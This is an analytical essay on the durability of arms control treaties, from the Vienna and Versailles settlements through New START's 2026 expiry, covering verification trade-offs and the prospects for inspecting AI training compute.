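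The usual reading is that France kept the peace after 1815 because it had a place in the new order, while Germany, which had none, broke it after 1919. But the victors also enforced the two settlements differently. In 1815 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised to act together against France for twenty years, and they quietly renewed the promise in 1818 while welcoming France back. After 1919 the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and a planned Anglo-American guarantee of French security lapsed with it. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, without British support. Nobody used force to stop German rearmament in 1935 or the march into the Rhineland in 1936.

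Two other settlements with Germany suggest that enforcement mattered more than fairness in making a settlement last. In the Locarno treaties of 1925, Germany negotiated as an equal and freely accepted its western border and the demilitarised Rhineland. Hitler broke that agreement too when he marched troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and the other powers did not enforce it. The terms of 1945 were far harsher than those of Versailles, with full occupation, division of the country and a greater loss of territory. The occupying powers stayed to enforce them, and Germany never tried to overturn the settlement by force.

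This favours enforcement as the explanation, though not conclusively. Locarno mostly confirmed terms that Germany had first accepted under duress, and the government that broke it had ambitions that no fair treaty would have satisfied. West Germany also gained a great deal after 1945. Fairness may also affect enforcement, because voters and politicians dislike risking war for terms they consider unjust. By the 1930s many people in Britain thought that Versailles had been too hard on Germany and saw little reason to fight over German troops on German soil. Versailles left Germany strong enough to recover but gave it little reason to accept its position, so the victors would have had to keep enforcing the treaty for decades. Milder terms might have needed less enforcement, but they probably would not have restrained Hitler.

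### When peace outlasts the terms

Evidence from wars shows fairly well that peace tends to last longer after a decisive victory than after a compromise, but it does not show that harsh terms are the reason. The finding also does not carry over directly to treaties, because peace can survive the failure of the terms that came with it. The Vienna settlement joined Belgium to the Netherlands as a barrier against France. When the Belgians broke away in 1830, the great powers recognised their independence at a conference in London rather than fight over it. Germany openly abandoned its disarmament in 1935, more than four years before the war in Europe began.

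The Korean armistice of 1953 is an even clearer case. It banned both sides from bringing in new types of weapon or adding to their stocks. The American-led United Nations Command accused the North of breaking this rule and renounced it in 1957, and the United States moved nuclear weapons into South Korea the following year. The armistice is a success of more than seventy years in a study of peace duration, but would count as a failure after four years in a study of arms control.

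The two outcomes differ because resuming a war does a state great harm, even if it dislikes the terms, while exceeding a weapons limit is easy and may go unnoticed. Peace can therefore last even when the terms are so unfavourable that a state stops obeying them. If a state secretly trained an AI model above an agreed limit, the agreement would have failed even if the two sides remained at peace.

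## Why arms control treaties between rivals held or ended

Six well-known arms control agreements between rivals, all now over, lasted between about two and thirty-one years. In each case, the parties agreed to terms they could accept at the time, and at least one government later decided it could do better without them.

### The naval ratio of 1922

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that strained their budgets. The navy took nearly a third of Japanese government spending. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries also stopped building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

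Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō accepted because he expected the United States to build a far larger lead in an open race. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on most of their western Pacific islands, so their fleets would have had trouble operating near Japan. The unequal ratio thus gave Japan reasonable security in its own waters, probably more than it could have achieved without a treaty.

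Many Japanese admirals never accepted this reasoning. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi agreed in London to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, over the objections of the naval staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. Opponents of the treaties then took over the navy's senior posts. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. It demanded equal limits at a further conference in London, walked out in January 1936 when the others refused, and was free of the treaty at the end of that year. The limits had been in force for thirteen years, and they ended through Japan's formal withdrawal rather than the cheating that Downs and colleagues describe.

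The admirals were wrong about the ratio Japan could achieve without a treaty. Between 1941 and 1944 the United States completed ten new battleships to Japan's two, a far worse ratio for Japan than the treaty's.

### The ban on missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 limited missile defences. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. If one shielded its cities, the other would fear losing that ability and build more missiles to get through. The treaty therefore allowed each country only two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

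The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, probably because for most of that time neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could build a missile defence that worked well. The United States shut its only site in 1976, a few months after finishing it. The United States also stayed in the treaty after a serious Soviet violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one. Washington protested, and Moscow denied the violation for six years before admitting it and taking the radar down.

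By 2001 North Korea and Iran were developing longer-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did nothing to restrain them. American engineers believed they could stop a few missiles, though not a full Russian attack. Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so it could not stop the United States from leaving the treaty and could do little in response at the time. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glider as his answer to American defences.

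### The ban on medium-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The final limit was the same for both countries, but the Soviet Union had to destroy more missiles to meet it. By 1991 it had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and Russia to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but their neighbours and rivals did not have to do the same. In 2007 Putin complained that other countries were acquiring such missiles, and said that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless it became global. The United States had a similar concern about China. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, estimated that about 95%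 of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire such missiles. Obama stayed in the treaty while pressing Russia to comply. President Trump withdrew from it on 2 August 2019. He gave Russian cheating as the reason but also mentioned China. Sixteen days later, the American military tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned.

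It is hard to tell how much the alleged cheating mattered by itself. The ABM Treaty had survived a violation that the Soviet Union later admitted, while the United States still wanted the treaty's limits. By 2019 the INF Treaty was preventing the United States from matching China, so the United States had less reason to spend years trying to bring Russia back into compliance.

### Equal limits for two blocs

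The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) was the most literal attempt to write a balance into law. In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, agreed that each group could have the same amount of non-nuclear equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals:

| Equipment | Limit for each group |
|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
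| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

The treaty was meant to stop either alliance from massing enough forces for a surprise attack. The parties destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment in its first few years.

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had entered into force, and the Soviet Union followed in December. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria joined in 2004. Under the treaty, these countries' tanks still counted towards the eastern limit, although the countries now belonged to the western alliance. The Baltic states, which had never been parties to the treaty, also joined NATO.

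In 1999 the parties tried to repair the treaty by signing an adapted version that replaced the two group limits with a limit for each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia kept its promise to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023. The NATO members then suspended their participation.

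The limits in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe were equal throughout, so the case is evidence against the idea that equal limits are enough to make a treaty last. It is less clear evidence that a treaty fails soon after it stops being balanced, because Russia stayed for sixteen years after the Warsaw Pact ended. The imbalance hardly mattered to Russia in the 1990s because it could not afford forces as large as the treaty allowed. The exception was near its northern and southern borders, where it won some relief from the limits in 1996.

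### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. For fifteen years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American officials estimated that these steps lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Breakout time is how long a party needs to gain a decisive capability after it stops complying, which here meant enough material for one bomb.

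Iran and the United States exchanged very different things in the nuclear deal, and the United States could more easily reverse its part. Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and needed years to rebuild its stock, while an American president could bring back sanctions by signing an order. President Obama had no prospect of winning the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, so the deal was a political commitment instead. In March 2015, while the parties were still negotiating, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

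Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The European parties wanted to keep the deal but could not give Iran the economic benefits it had been promised, because their companies feared losing access to the American market. Iran waited a year and then began exceeding the limits step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. In September 2025 the European parties had UN sanctions restored.

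The Iran nuclear deal kept all its parties for a little over two years after its limits took effect in January 2016. This fits Nyarko's finding that American agreements made outside the treaty process are less durable. It also shows that treating a state's outside option as a fact everyone can see can be misleading. Iran's programme and the power of American sanctions changed little between 2015 and 2018, yet Obama judged that the United States was better off with the deal and Trump judged the opposite.

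### New START and what followed it

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. The treaty allowed a single five-year extension, which Presidents Putin and Biden agreed to in 2021.

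Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but continued to observe the limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the main limits informally for another year. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reports that Trump called this a "good idea" but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed cap for the first time in more than half a century (PBS, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, 2026).

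American officials gave several reasons for letting the limits lapse. Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated", according to DW. RFE/RL quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, telling a disarmament conference in Geneva that a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". He also objected that the treaty's equal limits did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, and Liang quotes him calling this an "intolerable disadvantage".

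DiNanno wants the next agreement to cover every type of Russian nuclear weapon and to address the growth of China's arsenal. China refuses to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and says that the two countries with by far the most weapons should make cuts first. Trump has been less insistent than his officials, saying in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese.

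No binding agreement has replaced New START. On 11 February 2026 Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would observe the treaty's limits for as long as the United States did. Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed a similar six-month understanding. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not. In October, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Moscow did not yet see the conditions for resuming strategic stability talks, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков: Россия не видит условий для диалога с США по стратстабильности* (2026).

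The three-way summit in Shenzhen a month later changed little. Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and did not mention negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

### What caused the endings

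Most of the agreements had more than one weakness by the time they ended, so naming a main cause is partly a matter of judgement.

| Agreement | In force | Main cause of the end | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Change of government: opponents of the limits took control of Japan's navy | Japan's expansion in China |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Outsiders not bound: North Korea and Iran | Better interceptors, a weaker Russia, a new American president |
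| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Alleged Russian cheating | China not bound, a new American president |
| CFE Treaty | 1992–2023 (Russia suspended in 2007) | Alliances shifted | Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 (with the United States) | Change of government in Washington | Limits that would expire, missiles left out |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Outsider not bound: China | Alleged Russian cheating, uncounted weapons, the war in Ukraine |

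None of these treaties ended mainly because of new technology. It mattered in 2001 because it made missile defence look more useful. Since 2018, Russia has also been developing nuclear weapons that New START did not clearly cover.

Changes of government probably mattered more than the table suggests. Decisions by the United States ended four of the six agreements, one under Bush and three under Trump. In each case a Democratic president had signed or kept the agreement despite much the same complaint. Clinton stayed in the ABM Treaty while North Korea tested missiles, Obama stayed in the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it, and Biden extended New START after Trump's first administration had failed to bring China into the talks. The complaints came from real changes in the world, but these did not force the United States to leave.

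The usual argument for balance predicts that the party with the worst terms will leave. This was true of Japan and Russia when they left the naval and CFE treaties. But the United States left the other four agreements even though it had equal or better terms and was generally the stronger party. It left because it believed it would do even better outside them, as Friedman's and Fearon's models predict. A negotiator who considers only the weaker side's grievances may therefore overlook the party that is going to leave.

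The four agreements with equal limits nonetheless lasted longer than the two unequal ones. The equal ones were in force for 15 to 31 years, while the naval treaty lasted 13 and the Iran deal about two. The range for the equal agreements becomes 15 to 30 years if the CFE Treaty ended when Russia suspended it, after 15 years, and the INF Treaty ended when the United States first accused Russia of breaking it, after 26. This is only weak evidence that balance helps, because all four equal agreements date from the nuclear age, when great powers had strong reasons to avoid war, and the very unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty has outlasted them all.

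### Numerical limits between great powers

William Lippert, a researcher at Leiden University, looked for patterns in a larger group of 22 agreements that limited conventional forces in Europe, from the peace treaties of 1919 to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. He included only binding agreements between rivals.

With so few cases, a regression would say little, so Lippert used qualitative comparative analysis. The method looks for combinations of conditions that regularly occur together with an outcome. He considered four conditions:

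- whether the parties were great-power rivals
- whether the agreement set national limits, meaning a maximum number of troops or weapons for a whole country
- whether it demilitarised a particular area
- whether it involved delegation, which means handing tasks such as monitoring or settling disputes to another state or an international body

Lippert scored each agreement between 0 and 1 on every condition and on success. The success score took into account how long the agreement had been in effect, whether the parties still applied it, and whether they had gone to war and why. Thirteen agreements scored 1 and four scored 0. The INF Treaty scored 0.6, and the Washington and CFE treaties scored 0.4.

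Software then grouped the agreements by their conditions. One combination associated with failure was great-power rivalry with national limits but no delegation or demilitarised area. It covers the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty. Its consistency, a measure of how reliably the combination goes with failure, is the average of the four failure scores, (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75. Lippert concludes that agreements between great-power rivals tend to fail if they set national limits, and also if they lack delegation.

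The first conclusion has more support in his data than the second. Averaging his success scores for the 15 agreements that involved great-power rivals gives these figures:

| Agreements between great-power rivals | Number | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| With national limits | 8 | 0.48 |
| Without national limits | 7 | 0.86 |
| Without delegation | 10 | 0.64 |
| With delegation | 5 | 0.68 |

Delegation makes almost no difference here, because several agreements succeeded without it. Norway has kept the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen free of naval bases and fortifications under a treaty of 1920, and the Montreux Convention has governed warships in the Turkish Straits since 1936. Lippert's two conclusions also rest on the same four treaties, all of which had national limits and lacked delegation, so nobody can tell from them which of these two features caused the failures.

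The result for national limits counts against the claim that balanced agreements last, since rivals often use such limits to try to set a balance. The two cases of this kind that scored 1 both dealt with countries defeated in the Second World War: the agreements of 1943 to 1949 covering the defeated Axis countries in Europe, and the treaty of 1990 that capped the armed forces of a reunified Germany at 370,000 troops. Neither set national limits on the victors. But imposed terms did not reliably succeed. The peace treaties of 1919 scored only 0.4, and the terms the Soviet Union dictated to Finland in 1940 scored 0.

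Among the four treaties in the failing combination, the two with equal limits scored higher, with 0.6 for the INF treaty and 0.4 for the CFE treaty. The London treaties and the Anglo-German agreement both scored 0. The London treaties kept Japan below the other two main naval powers, and the Anglo-German agreement limited the German navy to 35% of the British one. Hitler renounced the Anglo-German agreement after less than four years.

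Depth may explain much of the difference between national limits and other agreements. A great power gives up little by keeping an Arctic island demilitarised, but a cap on its tanks or battleships affects whether it could win a war. Lippert doubts that demilitarising a small area would do much to reduce a rivalry that spans much of the world. Great powers may also adopt national limits when their rivalry is already intense, in which case the limits would fail more often even if they helped.

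One of Lippert's cases suggests that outside involvement might help such limits last. In 1996 Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia and Bosnia agreed to limit their heavy weapons in a ratio of 5:2:2. The agreement scored 1. None of the parties was a great power, and outsiders helped to run the agreement and had troops in Bosnia. It is hard to think of an outsider that could do the same for the United States and Russia.

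### Agreements made in uncertain times

Arms limits between adversaries are unusual. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, identified about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, when the Treaty of Utrecht required France to demolish Dunkirk's fortifications. That makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. The definition is broad and includes demilitarised zones, bans on whole types of weapon and terms that victors imposed, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

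Vaynman argues that political volatility explains why adversaries sign arms control agreements at some times and not at others. By volatility she means a change of leader, unrest or some other domestic event that might alter a country's foreign policy. She argues that the resulting uncertainty can help cooperation, although people usually think it does harm, because governments that are sure about each other have little use for a formal agreement. If they trust each other, informal restraint is enough, and if each is convinced that the other would cheat, neither will sign anything.

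Volatility can lead states to an agreement whether they previously trusted or distrusted each other. States that used to trust each other may hedge by putting their informal understanding in writing and exchanging some information. States that expected cheating may decide that cooperation is now worth the risk if they can monitor each other closely. Suppose a government was 90% sure that its rival would cheat, and a change of leader reduces this to 60%. The government still thinks cheating is more likely than not, but a treaty with strict monitoring may now be worth trying.

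The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had noted that President Reagan was in a weak position after the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met with him and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to accept limits. Neither government trusted the other, but they signed the treaty three months later.

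Some of the statistical support comes from Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which used agreements made between 1816 and 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences, but the most likely outcome is still no agreement. Trump arrived in Shenzhen in November 2026 just after his party had lost control of Congress, as Reagan's party had lost the Senate in 1986, but the visit led to no progress on arms control.

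The theory explains when states sign agreements, and Vaynman does not set out to show that the agreements do any good. It may also bear on how long they last, because if a new leader can make an agreement possible, a later one can end it. Iran elected a more conciliatory president in 2013 and reached its nuclear deal two years later. In 2016 the United States elected a president who rejected the deal.

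### The case against arms control

Some strategists think durable limits between rivals are a false hope. Colin Gray, who made the best-known version of this argument in the early 1990s, described a paradox in which the hostility that makes arms control necessary also prevents states from agreeing on anything important, and by the time they can agree, they no longer need to. Gray also thought arms control could be harmful, because democracies might keep their promises and disarm while aggressive states did not.

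The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that Gray helped to found, has developed the second point. Its analysts argue that Moscow has repeatedly broken agreements that Washington observed. Examples include the Krasnoyarsk radar and, worse, the huge biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran in secret after joining the 1972 convention banning such weapons. The analysts also doubt that American restraint produces restraint in return. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, observed in 1979 that the Soviet Union built more weapons whether the United States built more or cut back.

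Limits can also divert competition instead of ending it. After 1922 the naval powers put their money into large cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number.

Gray's paradox resembles the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised, and it probably holds for many shallow agreements. It is less convincing for the INF Treaty, under which the two superpowers destroyed a whole category of missiles, although in 1987 they still had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Gray could answer that Gorbachev had already begun to end the rivalry. But the meeting in Miami suggests that American officials did not yet know this, so they were not simply formalizing an existing friendship.

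Defenders of arms control also expect less of it than Gray demanded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes its main benefits as predictability and the avoidance of dangerous and expensive build-ups. A treaty can provide both while the parties remain rivals, and can do so for thirteen years even if it later collapses. Lippert's dissertation, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, also views such agreements more positively than negatively, on the grounds that the successful ones removed some causes of dispute.

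Some states have cheated on arms control treaties, which matters most where a secret violation could win a lasting advantage. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, went undetected for years. But a state that complies can still benefit from some limits even if its rival cheats on another treaty. Russia kept to New START's limits on warheads while, according to the United States and its allies, it was violating the INF Treaty.

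The end of New START may help show whether the treaty restrained the American and Russian arsenals. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators in 2010, told the Senate in February 2026 that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits, Liang reports. If the two arsenals grow quickly in the next few years, the treaty was probably holding them back. If they stay near 1,550 deployed warheads each, the sceptics will have a better case that it mostly recorded what both governments wanted anyway. China's growing arsenal will complicate the comparison, because it gives the United States a stronger reason to build than it did in 2010.

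## Verification and the cost of being inspected

New START allowed American and Russian inspectors to make up to 18 visits a year to each other's missile, submarine and bomber bases. Few rivals have ever agreed to that much inspection. Letting a rival look anywhere would settle any doubt about cheating, but most states refuse, even if they intend to comply, because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack it.

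### The inspection trade-off

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) models a state that might arm in secret and a second state that watches it. The first state can admit inspectors or stay closed, in which case the second must rely on its own spies and satellites. Any deal has to meet a transparency requirement, meaning that the chance of catching a cheat must be high enough to deter cheating. If the second state's own intelligence is good enough to meet this requirement, the two can make a "closed deal" without inspections.

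Otherwise they need an "open deal", which must also meet a security requirement. What the inspectors learn must not make attacking or out-arming the inspected state more attractive than keeping the deal. If no level of access meets both requirements, the states make no deal.

In simplified notation, the transparency requirement is

δ × [s + (1 − s)m] × B ≥ δ × s × G − c.

Here s is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given year, and m is the chance that the other state detects it if it has not succeeded. B is what the two states together gain from the deal compared with a conflict, G is what the cheat would gain from new weapons, and c is what the programme costs. The left side is the most the cheat could lose, weighted by the chance of losing it.

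Suppose the states are dividing something worth 10 points. A conflict now would leave the watching state with 5 and the other state with 2, and destroy the remaining 3. New weapons would raise the other state's prospects from 2 to 8. B is then 3 and G is 6. With δ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, a programme with a 30% chance of success each year requires a detection chance of at least 32%, and one with a 50% chance requires at least 85%.

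The security requirement also becomes stricter. The inspected state can expel the inspectors and arm openly, and the inspecting state can use what it has learned to attack, so the deal must be worth more than these two options combined. In the example, an open deal is impossible if inspections would raise the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict from 5 to more than 6.4. The limit is only 5.2 for the faster programme. A capability that a state can develop quickly therefore needs closer inspection, but those inspections must reveal less that would help the inspecting state in a conflict.

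If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states in this model could always make a deal, however large the prize for cheating. In the earlier example, a state had reason to cheat for the lasting prize only because a secret programme might succeed before anyone noticed.

### Iraq, battleships and medium-range missiles

Coe and Vaynman argue that after the Gulf War of 1991, no level of access for inspectors in Iraq could both reassure the United States and keep Saddam Hussein's regime secure. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, so intelligence gathered from outside was not enough to reassure the United States. Thorough inspections had to include Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to have him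 overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited presidential sites and found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the United States invaded anyway. This casts doubt on Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off.

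The naval powers of the 1920s did not need inspectors. A battleship took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Small excesses in tonnage could escape notice, but the Admiralty thought these were marginal. Land and air forces were harder to watch, because a factory for civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. France would accept limits on them only with inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

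The INF Treaty became possible once negotiators had reduced what inspectors could learn. The missiles it covered moved on trucks and could evade satellites, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The final treaty restricted where inspectors could go.

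The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart without opening them by using a detector to measure the neutrons they gave off (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

### When civilian and military uses look alike

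Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies allow solutions of this kind. They classified 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely they are used in the armed forces and the economy. A treaty needs more monitoring when the two uses are harder to tell apart, and that monitoring reveals more when the technology is more widely used. Some technologies changed over time and are counted more than once, so there are 29 cases.

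| | Few uses | Widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to tell apart | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology: some agreements, with intrusive inspections where needed | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology has an agreement |

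Nuclear technology shows why the number of uses matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a treaty needs inspectors inside the plant. But they learn little about the host country's army or its other industries, which made it easier for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to admit them.

Space technology moved from the best group to the worst. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and satellites supported many military and commercial activities. The superpowers tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. In the first talks, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans had no good way to show that it was harmless. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration concluded that inspections close enough to verify a ban would expose too much.

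Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, because a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe instead stress that the missiles themselves had changed. They now stood in underground silos, while civilian rockets still used large launch pads. Both changes probably helped, since the difference between military and civilian launchers mattered only if a government could see it.

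### How many treaties have inspections

Many of the treaties that states do sign have no means of checking compliance. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University. Nearly 40% have no oversight. In others, the parties can only consult each other or submit reports that nobody checks. The strictest treaties give an independent body the right to verify compliance. There were 17 new agreements of this strictest kind in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

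The figures come from a two-day research event and are best read as rough. For example, Wan and colleagues list SALT among the agreements with independent inspection, but the 1972 agreement relied on each side's own satellites for verification. A treaty without oversight may also not have needed it, for example if spies could count the ships it limited.

Wan and colleagues think that strong verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. The INF Treaty fits this only partly, because neither government trusted the other in 1987. The trade-off suggests a less demanding condition, that each side can tolerate what the inspectors will see.

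### The biological and chemical weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

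For the convention's first seventeen years in force, one of its most powerful members violated it on an enormous scale. A study of how long treaties last would count those years as a success. Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it had ended its own programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, another leading scientist in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme too.

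Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, attributes the failure to disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls, which biotechnology made harder to settle. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and inspectors might see valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

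Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare their stocks and relevant factories, and an international organisation in The Hague inspects both. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The trade-off between verification and secrecy still shaped the treaty's terms. Few military units handled chemical weapons, but chemicals are used throughout the civilian economy, and Vaynman and Volpe note that companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

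Some members have broken this convention as well. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used chlorine and the nerve agent sarin after it joined. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons. The following year a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in England, and Britain held Russia responsible. No member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country.

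The inspectors have been good at confirming that states destroyed the chemical weapons they declared, but much worse at finding what states hid. That is still far more than has been achieved under the biological convention. Part of the difference, however, is that a chemical arsenal fills bunkers while a biological programme can start from a few vials, so the same inspections would probably have found less of a biological programme.

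### What inspectors could see of AI

The Soviet programme stayed hidden partly because little of what it needed was visible from outside. Training a frontier model, by contrast, requires thousands of chips, a building to house them and a great deal of power. Inspectors could examine each of these, along with records of what the chips had done.

| What inspectors observe | What it would show | What it could expose |
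|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Whether a state has more computing power than it declared | How much computing power it could mobilise in a crisis, and where shortages lie |
| Power use | Whether chips are working, and perhaps on what | The timing of a developer's experiments, and possibly details of its models |
| Data-centre sites | Whether declared chips are still in place | Which sites support military or intelligence work, and so are worth attacking |
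| Records of training runs | Whether a run stayed below an agreed limit | How a leading developer trains its models |

Daley examines these risks for a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a set size. One data centre may serve commercial customers, permitted research and the armed forces at once. Records that look harmless now may also reveal more later, because the other side can store them and analyse them with better AI.

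Daley expects a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access. Something similar happened in talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check whether underground tremors were earthquakes or explosions, and the United States wanted seven. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

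Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic and call the obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable. They expect military and civilian AI to look different only deep inside the software, and they expect both armed forces and companies to use AI for almost everything. That would put AI in the same group as cyber weapons.

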